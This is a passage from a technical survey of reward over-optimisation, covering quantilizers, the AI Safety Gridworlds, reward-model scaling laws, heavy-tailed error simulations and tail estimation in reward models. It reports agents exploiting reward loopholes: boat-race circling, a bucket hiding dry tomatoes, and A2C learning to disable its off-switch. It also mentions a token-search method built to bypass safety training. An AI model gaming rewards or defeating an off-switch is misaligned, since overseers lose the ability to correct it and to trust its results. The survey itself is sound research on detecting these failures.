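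Each run of the quantilizer settles on either a goal tile or the false one, so its averages combine two different outcomes. With four goal tiles, it should choose a goal four times in five and average a true reward of 0.72. With two it should average 0.6, and with one 0.45. The threshold shouldn't matter, because all three thresholds admit the same tiles. The results for two and four goal tiles roughly fit these predictions, but with one goal tile, true reward falls from 0.378 to 0.049 as the threshold rises. That drop is far too large to be chance over 100 runs, so the simulated agent probably worked differently from the one the paper defines.

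The grid suits a quantilizer because it has so few false tiles that a tile chosen at random has an average error of only 0.04. Raising the false reward from 1 to a million would make no difference to a quantilizer that follows the definition, because the same tiles would pass the threshold. Adding false tiles would hurt it. With four false tiles and one goal tile, its average true reward would be 0.18. Heavy-tailed error is more like adding false tiles than raising the false reward, because as the threshold rises, overestimates make up almost everything that passes.

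Randomness alone doesn't protect an agent. In the paper's example, one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a false one. With many actions, a softmax agent spends nearly all its time in the false state. A quantilizer chooses at random between the two states, however many actions lead to each, so it picks the good one half the time.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small environments with a visible reward and a hidden performance function, which correspond to U and V. In some environments the two are identical and the difficulty comes from something else, such as a lava lake that shifts between training and testing, but five contain a reward error.

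| Environment | What the visible reward gets wrong | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | Stepping on a forbidden tile costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present | 30 |
| Side effects | Pushing a box into a spot from which it can't return costs nothing | 5 beside a wall, 10 in a corner |
| Boat race | Each clockwise move onto an arrow tile earns 3 points, even if the boat only goes back and forth | At most 150 per episode |
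| Tomato watering | A bucket over the agent's head makes dry tomatoes look watered | At most the number of tomatoes, at each step |
| Off-switch | An interrupted agent loses a point per step, which the performance function ignores | At most 100 per episode, as an underestimate |

Every error has a fixed maximum, because episodes last at most 100 steps and each step has a limited reward. The researchers trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both learned to exploit the first four errors, and A2C also learned to disable the off-switch. A loophole doesn't have to add much reward for an algorithm to learn to exploit it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* reports that in the video game that inspired the boat race, going in circles scored only about 20% more than winning.

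Adding a heavy-tailed error to these environments wouldn't be enough to test the theorems, because the training settings would cut off the tail. The researchers divided A2C's rewards by the largest reward available in a single step and capped Rainbow's estimates of future reward at 50. With that cap, future rewards of 50 and a million would both be estimated at 50. The agents also started untrained, with no penalty for moving away from a trusted policy, so the results have little bearing on KL penalties or quantilizers. Leike and colleagues warn that a test suite can reveal problems but can't prove there are none.

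Carey did test quantilizers, on the three games described earlier. The mismatch between proxy and true reward produced a different kind of error in each:

- In the hill-driving game, the proxy was how far right the car was at each step, while the true reward was −1 per step until it finished. An agent trained on the proxy stayed on the right-hand hill and never crossed the finish line, so its error grew with every step.
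- In the hopping game, the proxy (forward lean, in radians) and the true reward (time upright plus distance travelled) have different units, so the size of U − V means little, though this doesn't affect a quantilizer.
- In pinball, the penalty for trapping the ball was λ times the share of time that it spent trapped, so the error lay between 0 and λ.

Carey compared quantilizers with q from 0.5 down to 0.01, using five training runs for each. In the driving and hopping games, a smaller q gave a higher proxy reward, as expected. Pinball had no clear trend, so lowering q did not reliably make the quantilizers optimise harder, and the pinball results can't show what harder optimisation does. The number of recordings of human play also limited how rare an error could be. The largest set had 3,835 recordings, so no quantilizer in the study could imitate behaviour that people produce once in a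 million attempts.

### A reward model in place of the truth

An experimenter can't write down the true reward for a language model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human raters. Most later tests of over-optimisation in language models have used the same approach.

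The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers kept a tenth of the labels for checking and used the rest to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N with N up to 60,000, and recorded the gold score without optimising it.

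The gold score first rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and set the base policy's gold score to zero. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy and on the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then checked it against new data up to N = 60,000, so it passed a real test of prediction.

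These formulas imply a catastrophic outcome if optimisation continues long enough. For best-of-N, the gold score returns to the base level at twice the d of its peak, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at N = 100, that happens at about N = 5 million. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to the base level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Beyond those points, the predicted score falls without limit in both cases, whereas independent heavy-tailed error would leave true reward near the base level. However, the formulas only summarise the data and may not hold at such high KL divergence.

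The error tail in this experiment came from whatever the proxy failed to learn about the gold model, not from a choice by the researchers. The proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d, which hints at the tail's shape. The best of N Gaussian scores grows about this way, rising by a third between N = 1,000 and N = 60,000. With a Pareto of tail index 3, the best score would roughly quadruple. The proxy rewards therefore look light-tailed over this range, although the researchers couldn't find a simple formula that fitted them well.

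Gao and colleagues also showed that if true reward is Gaussian, and the error is independent of it and either Gaussian or confined to a narrow range, true reward should keep rising with the proxy. In their experiments it fell, so either the error had some other distribution or something besides independent noise contributed. They favoured the second explanation. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so after extra length stops helping, which makes its error depend on true reward.

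More training data for the proxy raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how large a KL divergence a developer should allow for a given number of comparisons.

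More surprisingly, policies trained with and without the KL penalty had the same gold score at any given KL divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. This is compatible with the results of *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), even though policies trained on an ordinary proxy did much better there with the penalty than without it. The unpenalised policy in that experiment ended with a high KL divergence and poor performance, as one would expect if it had simply gone past the peak. Comparing policies at the end of training can't show whether a penalty does more than stop them early.

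The later paper also trained a proxy to be pessimistic about unfamiliar answers. Policies optimised on it without any penalty performed well despite a large KL divergence from the base policy. This fits the proofs, in which such divergence does harm only if the reward has errors the policy can exploit.

Khalaf and colleagues studied the shape of the true-reward curve. They state that under best-of-N, any bounded, non-negative true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. An experimenter who had seen a peak would then know that true reward never recovers. As a general statement, however, this is wrong. Suppose the answers in a ranking are:

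- right half the time in the bottom 90%
- always right from there up to the top 0.1%
- always wrong from there up to the top 0.001%
- always right above that.

Best-of-N is then right 55% of the time at N = 1, 92% at N = 20, 10% at N = 10,000 and almost 100% at N = 1 million. Its accuracy can change direction twice because the calibration curve here does.

### Errors drawn from a chosen distribution

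Gui and colleagues drew both rewards from known distributions, without using language models. This let them compare best-of-N under light and heavy tails with everything else held equal. They tested every combination of three distributions of true reward, nine kinds of error and six correlations between U and V, for a total of 162 conditions.

Their main distribution of true reward was uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other two were a binary distribution, for right-or-wrong answers, and a Gaussian. The errors were Gaussian, Laplace, or Student-t with 30, 10, 6, 4, 3 or 2.5 degrees of freedom, plus a ninth kind whose spread was proportional to the size of the true reward. The researchers rescaled the error to produce correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The error's standard deviation was 1.73 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.33 at 0.95.

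Matching conditions this way keeps the comparison fair, since the heavy-tailed and light-tailed proxies have the same correlation with the true reward. But it excludes the heaviest tails, because a Student-t error with 2 degrees of freedom or fewer has infinite variance and cannot be rescaled to give the proxy a correlation of 0.5.

For each condition, the researchers drew 20,000 sets of 512 outputs and calculated the true reward of best-of-N at 18 values of N from 1 to 512. They counted true reward as having fallen only if it was lower at N = 512 than at its peak by more than chance could explain, using a 95% interval that accounts for choosing the peak after seeing the results.

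With uniform true reward, the results divided cleanly by tail:

| Error | Conditions with a fall by N = 512, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 |
| Laplace | 0 |
| Student-t, 30 degrees of freedom | 0 |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 0 |
| Student-t, 6 degrees of freedom | 6 |
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 6 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 6 |
| Student-t, 2.5 degrees of freedom | 6 |
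| Spread proportional to true reward | 0 |

The theorem on independent error implies that true reward eventually returns to the base level in all 36 Student-t conditions, so a test up to N = 512 missed 12 of the 36 collapses. The factor N^(−1/ν) sets how slowly the gain disappears, where ν is the degrees of freedom. At N = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but still 0.81 for ν = 30.

Even where the simulations found a fall in true reward, they didn't necessarily show all of it. With ν = 2.5 and a correlation of 0.5, true reward fell by 0.495 from its peak. The approximation for Student-t error given earlier puts true reward at about 0.4 above the base level when N is 512, so it had lost more than half of its gain but not all.

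The division was less clean for the other distributions of true reward.

| True reward | Fall | Plateau or unclear | Still highest at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24 | 10 | 20 |
| Right or wrong | 28 | 19 | 7 |
| Gaussian | 17 | 6 | 31 |

With Gaussian true reward, at least seven of the 24 conditions with ν of 6 or less showed no fall. A Gaussian has no upper limit, so a larger sample contains better outputs as well as larger errors, and the better outputs can offset the errors for a while. With right-or-wrong answers there were 28 falls. Only 24 conditions had ν of 6 or less, so some of these falls must have occurred with lighter tails. Neither Gaussian error nor Student-t error with ν = 30 produced a fall under any of the three distributions.

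A higher correlation delayed the fall and made it smaller. For ν = 2.5 and uniform true reward, the peak moved from N = 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to N = 32 at 0.95, and the fall shrank from 0.495 to 0.296. For ν = 6 and a correlation of 0.95, the peak was at N = 128 and the fall was 0.018.

The size of the errors explains the delay. True reward can't exceed 1.73, so an error of 2 lifts an average output above the best possible output with no error. With ν = 2.5, an error above 2 occurs about once in 20 outputs when the correlation is 0.5, but only about once in 1,000 when it is 0.95. At the higher correlation, best-of-N therefore has to draw more outputs before such errors appear regularly. The tail index is the same in both cases, so true reward still eventually returns to the base level.

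This result differs from the earlier calculation for right-or-wrong answers, in which tripling the scale of the error hardly moved the peak, because that calculation applies when the range of true reward is small compared with the scale of the error. Here the range is 3.46, much wider than a typical error at a correlation of 0.95, so most of the ranking reflects real differences in quality and only the very top reflects error.

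An experimenter who improves a reward model until its correlation with true reward is 0.95 may therefore conclude that the problem is gone, when it only appears at a larger N. With ν = 6, a test that stopped at N = 128 would have shown true reward rising throughout.

### Gaussian errors with unequal spread

Gui and colleagues ran 12 more conditions to separate the effect of heavy-tailed error from the effect of error that depends on true reward. True reward was again uniform and every error was Gaussian, but the spread of the error changed with true reward. The spread was widest for the best outputs in six conditions and for the worst outputs in the other six. The widest spread was about 7.4 times the narrowest.

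When the best outputs had the widest errors, true reward was highest at N = 512 for all six correlations. When the worst outputs did, true reward peaked at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32 for correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, then fell by amounts ranging from 1.939 down to 0.600. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95 there was no fall up to N = 512, although theory predicts one at larger N.

With Gaussian errors, true reward fell by 1.939, which is more than its highest possible value of 1.73. It must therefore have ended at least 0.2 below the base level, so best-of-512 did worse than picking an output at random. At the same correlation of 0.5, the heaviest tail in the main experiment produced a fall only a quarter as large, and that fall began later. To an experimenter who saw only the two true-reward curves, the one with Gaussian errors would look more like the result of a heavy tail.

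This is hard to detect with common measures of quality. In the condition with a correlation of 0.8, the proxy ranked the better of two outputs higher 82.8% of the time. Most developers would consider that a good reward model, but true reward peaked at N = 32 and then fell toward the lowest possible value.

Unequal error spread is harmful only if the errors are wider for bad outputs. In some conditions of the main experiment, the spread grew with the magnitude of the true reward, and the errors were equally wide for the best and worst outputs. Wide errors therefore gave neither group an advantage over the other. The best outputs won because their true reward was higher, so none of these conditions showed a fall.

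### Training on a heavy-tailed reward

None of these 174 conditions tests the KL penalty, because testing it requires training a policy. The most direct recent attempt is the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues raised proxy scores to a high power. Under a KL penalty, quality rose and then collapsed.

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and trained a proxy with 0.5 billion parameters on human comparisons. A stronger reward model served as the gold model. Raising scores to the eighth power turns a 2 into 256 and a 3 into 6,561. If the original scores have a Gaussian tail, the new ones have a heavy tail, though lighter than any power law. Training lasted up to 1,500 steps with β fixed at 1, and the researchers measured the gold score on 128 new prompts every ten steps.

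They also replaced the KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. The gold score was then much steadier and typically rose and levelled off where the KL runs had collapsed. This agrees with the theory that limiting large probability ratios protects against heavy tails.

There are other possible explanations. If the original scores are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1, taking the eighth power multiplies their spread by about 1,400. With β still at 1, the penalty is then weaker relative to the reward by the same factor, which might allow a collapse whatever the tail. A run on the original scores with β reduced by that factor would help separate the effect of scale from the effect of the tail. The Rényi comparison has a similar problem. For a given policy, Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so at equal β the Rényi penalties were at least as strict as the KL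 penalty.

Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. Standard GRPO divides each reward by the spread within the group, which removes the problem of scale but also most of the heavy tail. In a group of eight answers, no reward can be more than about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, however large it was originally. A policy trained this way isn't maximising the average proxy reward that appears in the KL theorems.

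In a second version of the experiment, the researchers added random noise from a Weibull distribution to the scores and saw the same pattern. If the noise is drawn again each time an answer is scored, it doesn't represent the error in the theorems either. Such noise averages to zero for every answer, so no answer is reliably overrated and the policy can't learn to exploit the noise. It can still disrupt training by making individual updates erratic. A test of catastrophic Goodhart requires error that is fixed for each answer, so that an overrated answer gets the same inflated score every time.

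No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a policy with a KL penalty on a reward whose error is heavy-tailed, fixed for each output and independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues used a proxy that rewarded the word "the", and its error is fixed for each output. But an answer with 200 copies of "the" is also bad, so a fall in quality could come from the error's dependence on true reward as easily as from its heavy tail.

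## Measurements of the error tail in trained reward models

Experimenters can choose the error tail in a simulation, but they have to measure it in a trained reward model. Observing the error X = U − V directly requires knowing the true reward V. Some researchers have instead measured the tail of the scores U and inferred the error tail from it. Their results mostly suggest light tails. Others have used maths and coding questions with known answers, where V is whether the answer is correct. They have found some reward models that make best-of-N worse than picking at random, but apparently not because of heavy tails.

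### The Hill estimator

The statistician Bruce Hill proposed the classic estimator of the tail index in 1975. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, so that U₁ is the highest, and decide how many of the top scores, k, to treat as the tail. Then

estimate of 1/α = (1/k) · Σ log( Uᵢ / Uₖ₊₁ ), with i running from 1 to k

This works because, for Pareto scores above any threshold, the logarithm of the score divided by the threshold averages exactly 1/α.

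Suppose the five highest scores are 20, 10, 8, 6 and 5, and k is 4. Dividing the first four by 5 gives 4, 2, 1.6 and 1.2, whose logarithms average 0.68. The estimated tail index is therefore 1/0.68, or about 1.5. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √k, which here is half the estimate, so an estimate from only four scores is very imprecise.

Some papers report the Hill estimate of 1/α, and others report α. *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) gives α = 2.52 for daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, which corresponds to a Hill estimate of 0.40. The paper treats this as evidence that returns have a heavier tail than a Gaussian, not as proof of a power law, because the estimator assumes a power law.

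That caution matters because the Hill estimator gives a positive number for almost any tail. The table shows its average value in very large samples.

| Distribution | Top 10% of scores | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Student-t (3 degrees of freedom) | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Pareto (minimum 1, index 3) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

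A single estimate of 0.3 could come from any of these. They differ in whether the estimate levels off or keeps falling as k shrinks, so analysts usually plot it against k (a Hill plot) and look for a flat stretch.

Flat stretches can be hard to find. *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (Liang and Nolde, 2026) notes that the estimate is often sensitive to the fraction of the sample used. If k is too large, ordinary scores bias the estimate, and if it is too small, the estimate is mostly noise. For some heavy-tailed distributions the estimate converges so slowly that statisticians speak of "Hill horror plots", according to *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025). Estimation is difficult even for a distribution that is exactly Pareto above some point if the analyst doesn't know where that point is.

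The Hill estimate depends on where zero is on the score scale, but a reward model's zero is arbitrary because training uses only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score in the worked example lowers the estimate from 0.68 to 0.31, which raises the tail index from 1.5 to 3.3, even though the ranking of responses stays the same.

### Plots and fitted tails

A quantile plot, or Q–Q plot, compares the sorted scores with the values that a reference distribution would give at the same ranks. If the points form a straight line, the scores have the reference distribution's shape. If they curve upwards at the right-hand end, the scores have a heavier upper tail than the reference. The exponential is the useful reference here because it lies on the boundary between light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions.

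A log-survival plot graphs the logarithm of the share of scores above x against x. An exponential tail gives a straight downward line, a Gaussian tail bends down ever more steeply, and a heavy tail flattens out. Adding a constant to every score moves the plot sideways without changing its shape.

Analysts can also fit a curve to the top scores. For most common distributions, the amount y by which a score exceeds a high threshold approximately follows

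P(excess > y) = (1 + ξ·y/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. This is the generalised Pareto distribution. A positive ξ means a power law with tail index 1/ξ, zero means an exponential excess, and a negative ξ means that the scores have a maximum. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard error of the fitted ξ as about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of scores above the threshold. With 300 such scores, the error is about 0.06 when ξ is near zero. That is enough to tell a tail index of 5 (ξ = 0.2) from an exponential, if the threshold is high enough for the formula to hold.

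A tail can be heavy even when ξ = 0. This is true of the log-normal distribution and of the heavy tails Zhang and colleagues studied that are lighter than any power law. Theorem 1 applies to all of them. An analyst who relies on the Hill estimator or on ξ can therefore miss a tail heavy enough to make a KL penalty fail. The exponential quantile plot and the log-survival plot can reveal such a tail if the sample extends far enough into it.

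### The first measurements of reward models

Kwa and colleagues were the first to try to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. They chose two open models that did reasonably well on a standard benchmark, a small OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha.

They fed each model 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had the chat model Llama 2 7B write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

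- On random tokens, the Pythia model's scores were close to Gaussian.
- On random tokens, Starling's scores had a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian. The exponential plot had one outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere.
- On Llama's text, Starling's scores were roughly Gaussian with a longer lower tail. The exponential plot bent downwards and the Hill estimate never settled.

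The researchers call Starling's result on random tokens ambiguous, which seems fair. Taken at face value, its Hill estimate of 0.20 means a tail index of 5. With Student-t error of that index, best-of-N performance on right-or-wrong answers would peak at around N = 23. But a Gaussian also gives 0.20 if k covers the top few percent of scores, and the estimate depends on where zero is, which is arbitrary for Starling's scores. Fitting ξ to the top 300 scores would have been a better test.

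The result on Llama's text is more relevant than the one on random tokens, because the theorems concern the distribution of scores under the base policy. It is also clearer, because the downward bend in the exponential plot is evidence against both log-normal and power-law tails. But the sample of 16,000 replies is too small to rule out rare extreme scores. If one reply in 100,000 had an enormous score, a sample of this size would have an 85% chance of containing none.

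To look further into the tail, Kwa and colleagues searched directly for high-scoring text. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly swaps tokens to raise a score and was developed to bypass language models' safety training. After 1,000 rounds, the best sequence scored 2.24 on Starling.

Consider a policy that writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. The sequence has a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama, so the KL divergence is

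0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats

The average reward rises by only about 0.026. (The paper prints the gain as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), which is 0.019, but its stated figure of 0.0257 is right if the base average is −0.3329.) A policy that kept only the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's outputs would have the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and if the scores were Gaussian, it would raise the average by nearly five standard deviations.

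This sequence is useless for exploiting a KL penalty because it is so improbable that it would need a score of about 13,000 to raise the average score by 1 with a KL divergence of 0.1 nats.

The search is weaker evidence about the tail in general, because it selected text for its score without considering whether Llama might plausibly write it. If the sequence used all 133 tokens, its negative log-probability under Llama was about 10 nats per token, compared with 10.4 for tokens picked uniformly at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000. A policy that exploits a KL penalty needs text with a high ratio of score to negative log-probability, so a search for that ratio would test the theorem more directly.

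### From the score to the error

How much does a light tail in the scores U say about the error X?

If error and true reward are independent, it says a great deal. Let m be the median of V. Whenever X exceeds x and V is at least m, the score exceeds x + m, so

P(U > x + m) ≥ ½ · P(X > x)

A heavy upper tail in the error would therefore appear in the scores at no less than half its frequency.

Independence isn't needed if true reward has a lower bound. If the worst possible answer has V = 0, for example, an error above x means a score above x, so the scores have at least as heavy an upper tail as the error. A heavy error tail can therefore be missing from the scores only in the unusual case described earlier, where huge overestimates coincide with hugely negative true rewards. This is hard to imagine on a maths problem, but easier for an agent that can do a great deal of damage.

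The reverse inference is less safe, because heavy-tailed scores may come from heavy-tailed true reward or from right answers that occasionally score very high.

### Best-of-Tails

Hsu and colleagues use the Hill estimator in a method called Best-of-Tails. The method draws N answers to a prompt, estimates the tail of their scores, and uses the estimate to decide how strongly to favour the highest-scoring answer. They use "heavy tail" in a different sense from the one used so far, which affects what their results show.

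They first divide scores by an assumed maximum so that they run from 0 to 1. They then study the gap 1 − r between each score r and the maximum, with the model

P(gap ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ)

and estimate κ from the top K scores:

estimate of κ = (1/K) · Σ log( (1 − r₍K+1₎) / (1 − rᵢ) )

A large κ means that many answers score close to the maximum, which the paper calls a heavy tail. With K = 3, if the four highest scores are 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the estimate of κ is 1.7. If they are 0.50, 0.45, 0.42 and 0.40, the estimate is 0.1, which counts as a light tail.

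None of these tails is heavy in the usual sense, because the scores have a maximum. The generalised Pareto shape for this model is ξ = −κ, so the paper's labels reverse the usual order of light and heavy. As κ falls towards zero, the tail approaches an exponential, the heaviest tail this model allows, but the paper calls that case light.

The estimate also depends on the assumed maximum. Doubling the maximum changes the first set of scores to 0.495, 0.475, 0.45 and 0.40 and lowers the estimate from 1.7 to 0.13, so the same answers go from heavy-tailed to light-tailed. Reward models that output unbounded scores have no obvious maximum to divide by.

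The selection rule then uses a divergence of order

1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts. An order near 1 reproduces the KL penalty, and an order of 2 reproduces the more cautious chi-squared penalty. A prompt with many scores near the maximum therefore gets the more cautious rule. That is a sensible precaution, whatever one calls it, because when dozens of answers crowd against the ceiling, small differences in score probably say little about which is best.

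Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on two sets of maths problems, multiple-choice questions in maths and chemistry, and open-ended requests, using four reward models and N up to 1,024. Ordinary best-of-N often lost true reward at large N, while Best-of-Tails generally kept its gains. On 500 open-ended prompts with 1,024 answers each, κ varied widely from prompt to prompt, so a single setting would suit many prompts badly.

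The estimates are noisy. With K = √N, the estimate for a prompt with 1,024 answers uses the top 32 and has a standard error of about 18% of κ. With 49 answers, it uses the top 7, and the standard error rises to about 38%. The researchers warn that the estimate becomes unreliable below about 50 answers, and that scores that form several separate clusters can distort it. More fundamentally, κ describes the scores of right and wrong answers mixed together, so it can't show whether high scores are errors.

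### Tail excess with known answers

Gui and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones. They paired each of 13 trained reward models with each of five tasks from the public PPE dataset, for 65 pairs. The tasks were competition maths (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), multiple-choice questions across many subjects (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+), and instructions that a program can check (IFEval). The dataset has about 500 prompts per task with 32 answers each, and four language models generated the answers.

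For every pairing, the researchers calculated the tail excess, here the share of correct answers among the four highest-scored answers in each set of 32 minus the share among all 32. It was positive in 59 pairings and negative in six. All six were on MBPP+, a coding benchmark.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one | Tail excess | Best N | Accuracy lost between best N and N = 32 |
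|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

With the largest loss, 0.171, about 17 more programs in every 100 were wrong than if the developer had picked one at random. Four of the six models did best at N = 1, so using them to choose among any larger number of samples made the results worse. They were the only four that ranked a right program above a wrong one less than half the time, as Yano and colleagues' rule for going from one sample to two predicts. One of them, Nemotron, has 340 billion parameters, so large models can have this problem too.

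None of these results looks like the effect of independent heavy-tailed error, which can bring true reward back to the base level but not below it. With independent error, the tail excess could be negative only through sampling noise. Because the measure uses only ranks, this holds on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. A clearly negative tail excess is therefore evidence that error depends on true reward.

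For the same reason, the sign of the tail excess can't detect the collapse in Theorem 5. If answers are right half the time and the error is independent Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and scale 1, best-of-N eventually loses almost all of its gain. But answers in the top eighth of scores are right 74% of the time, for a tail excess of +0.24, and those in the top 1% are right 64% of the time, for an excess of +0.14. An auditor who checked only for negative values would pass this reward model. The auditor would have to notice that the excess shrinks higher up the ranking, which is hard with 32 answers per prompt because the top eighth contains only four.

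Ranks contain no information about the tail of the scores either. Khalaf and colleagues, whose framework Gui and colleagues build on, replace every score with its quantile, so Gaussian and Pareto scores end up with the same distribution. A developer who uses a KL penalty therefore has to measure the raw scores.

Starling 7B-alpha is the only reward model in both studies. Its scores looked light-tailed on Llama's text, yet it selected Python programs poorly. This fits Kwa and colleagues' suggestion that over-optimisation in current reward models comes from dependence rather than heavy tails. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used very different text, and the tail of Starling's scores on the Python programs has not been measured.

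The highest-scored wrong programs looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, had roughly three more lines, and were slightly more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function, and to document it. They were 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or test assertions. These differences don't prove what drove the reward models' scores. But if the models give higher scores to tidy-looking code, and such code is often subtly wrong, that would explain how error comes to depend on correctness.

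The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +0.130 on programs from Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on programs from Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excess of the other five reward models also changed sign depending on which model wrote the programs. The error tail therefore depends on both the reward model and the base policy, so a developer who changes the base policy needs to measure it again.

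As a check, Gui and colleagues included a deliberately crude scorer based on verbosity. Its tail excess was negative on all five tasks, which shows that the method can detect problems outside code. Such problems are probably not limited to code in general, since Hsu and colleagues saw accuracy fall on maths and multiple-choice questions too. However, some of their reward models were small and old, and they tested up to N = 1,024, while the PPE data stop at 32.

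### Changing the input format

The same researchers ran a more controlled test with a larger pool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems (MATH-500) and each of 1,319 easier problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored every answer in two formats, with and without the question, giving 16 combinations of task, model and format.

No reward model had a drop in accuracy larger than chance could explain when the question was included. One did when only the answer was included, with Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500 peaking at N = 4 and losing six percentage points by N = 256.

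Removing the question could explain the result, since it is hard to grade an answer to an unknown problem. But the answer-only format also presented the answer as the user's message, whereas the reward model normally receives the question as the user's message and the answer as the assistant's reply. To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the normal layout and either replaced the question with "[Question omitted]" or substituted a question from a different problem.

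| What Tulu-3 8B saw | Chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one | Excess in the top 1% | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 256 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.741 | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 (−0.012 to 0.022) |
| Answer alone, as the user's message | 0.581 | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 (0.032 to 0.088) |
| Question omitted, normal layout | 0.698 | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 (−0.007 to 0.023) |
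| Wrong question, normal layout | 0.613 | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 (−0.014 to 0.034) |

Hiding the question in the normal layout did little harm, so the missing question can't explain the fall by itself. The misplaced answer is the more likely cause, perhaps because the reward model had rarely or never seen that layout in training. The top-scored answers in the failing format were shorter than average and less likely to contain a boxed final answer, so the reward model wasn't simply favoring longer answers.

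The answers and the reward model's weights were identical in all four rows, so the change in format alone altered the error, and it did so throughout the ranking, not only at the extreme. An exact calculation gave a best N of 3 for the failing format, which means the calibration curve turns near the 75th percentile. The negative excess again suggests dependence. This reward model may or may not have heavy-tailed error, but the test provides no evidence that such error caused the fall.

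### Which measurement predicts a fall

A developer would like a measurement that warns of trouble in advance. Gui and colleagues compared three on the 65 pairings:

- tail excess
- rank accuracy, meaning how often the reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one
- the spread of the top scores, which needs no known answers.

They split each pairing's prompts into two halves. They used one half to calculate the measurements and, if tail excess was negative, to choose a cap on N, then checked on the other half whether the cap raised accuracy. They also repeated this with the halves swapped, which gave 130 tests in total. The cap clearly helped in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA.

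They scored each measurement by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the measurement gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen test where the cap helped than to a randomly chosen test where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Measurement | Area under the ROC curve | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
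| Spread of the top scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

Tail excess and rank accuracy were about equally good at predicting failure. The interval for the difference between them includes zero, and the researchers say their data don't show tail excess to be the better predictor. This makes sense because the six failures came from reward models that ranked programs at close to chance or worse. The two measurements can disagree in simulations, where a proxy with 82.8% rank accuracy still failed in one condition, but no trained model in this set behaved that way.

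There are also only nine cases, nearly all involving Python programs, and they are probably not all independent because each pairing appears twice. Replacing a single reward model could noticeably change these numbers.

The poor result for spread is a reason for caution about methods that use only reward scores, because scores alone don't show which answers are correct. But spread doesn't measure tail shape, and it may partly reflect the different scales that reward models use. Nobody has yet compared a Hill estimate or a fitted ξ against these outcomes.

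### The scores of wrong answers

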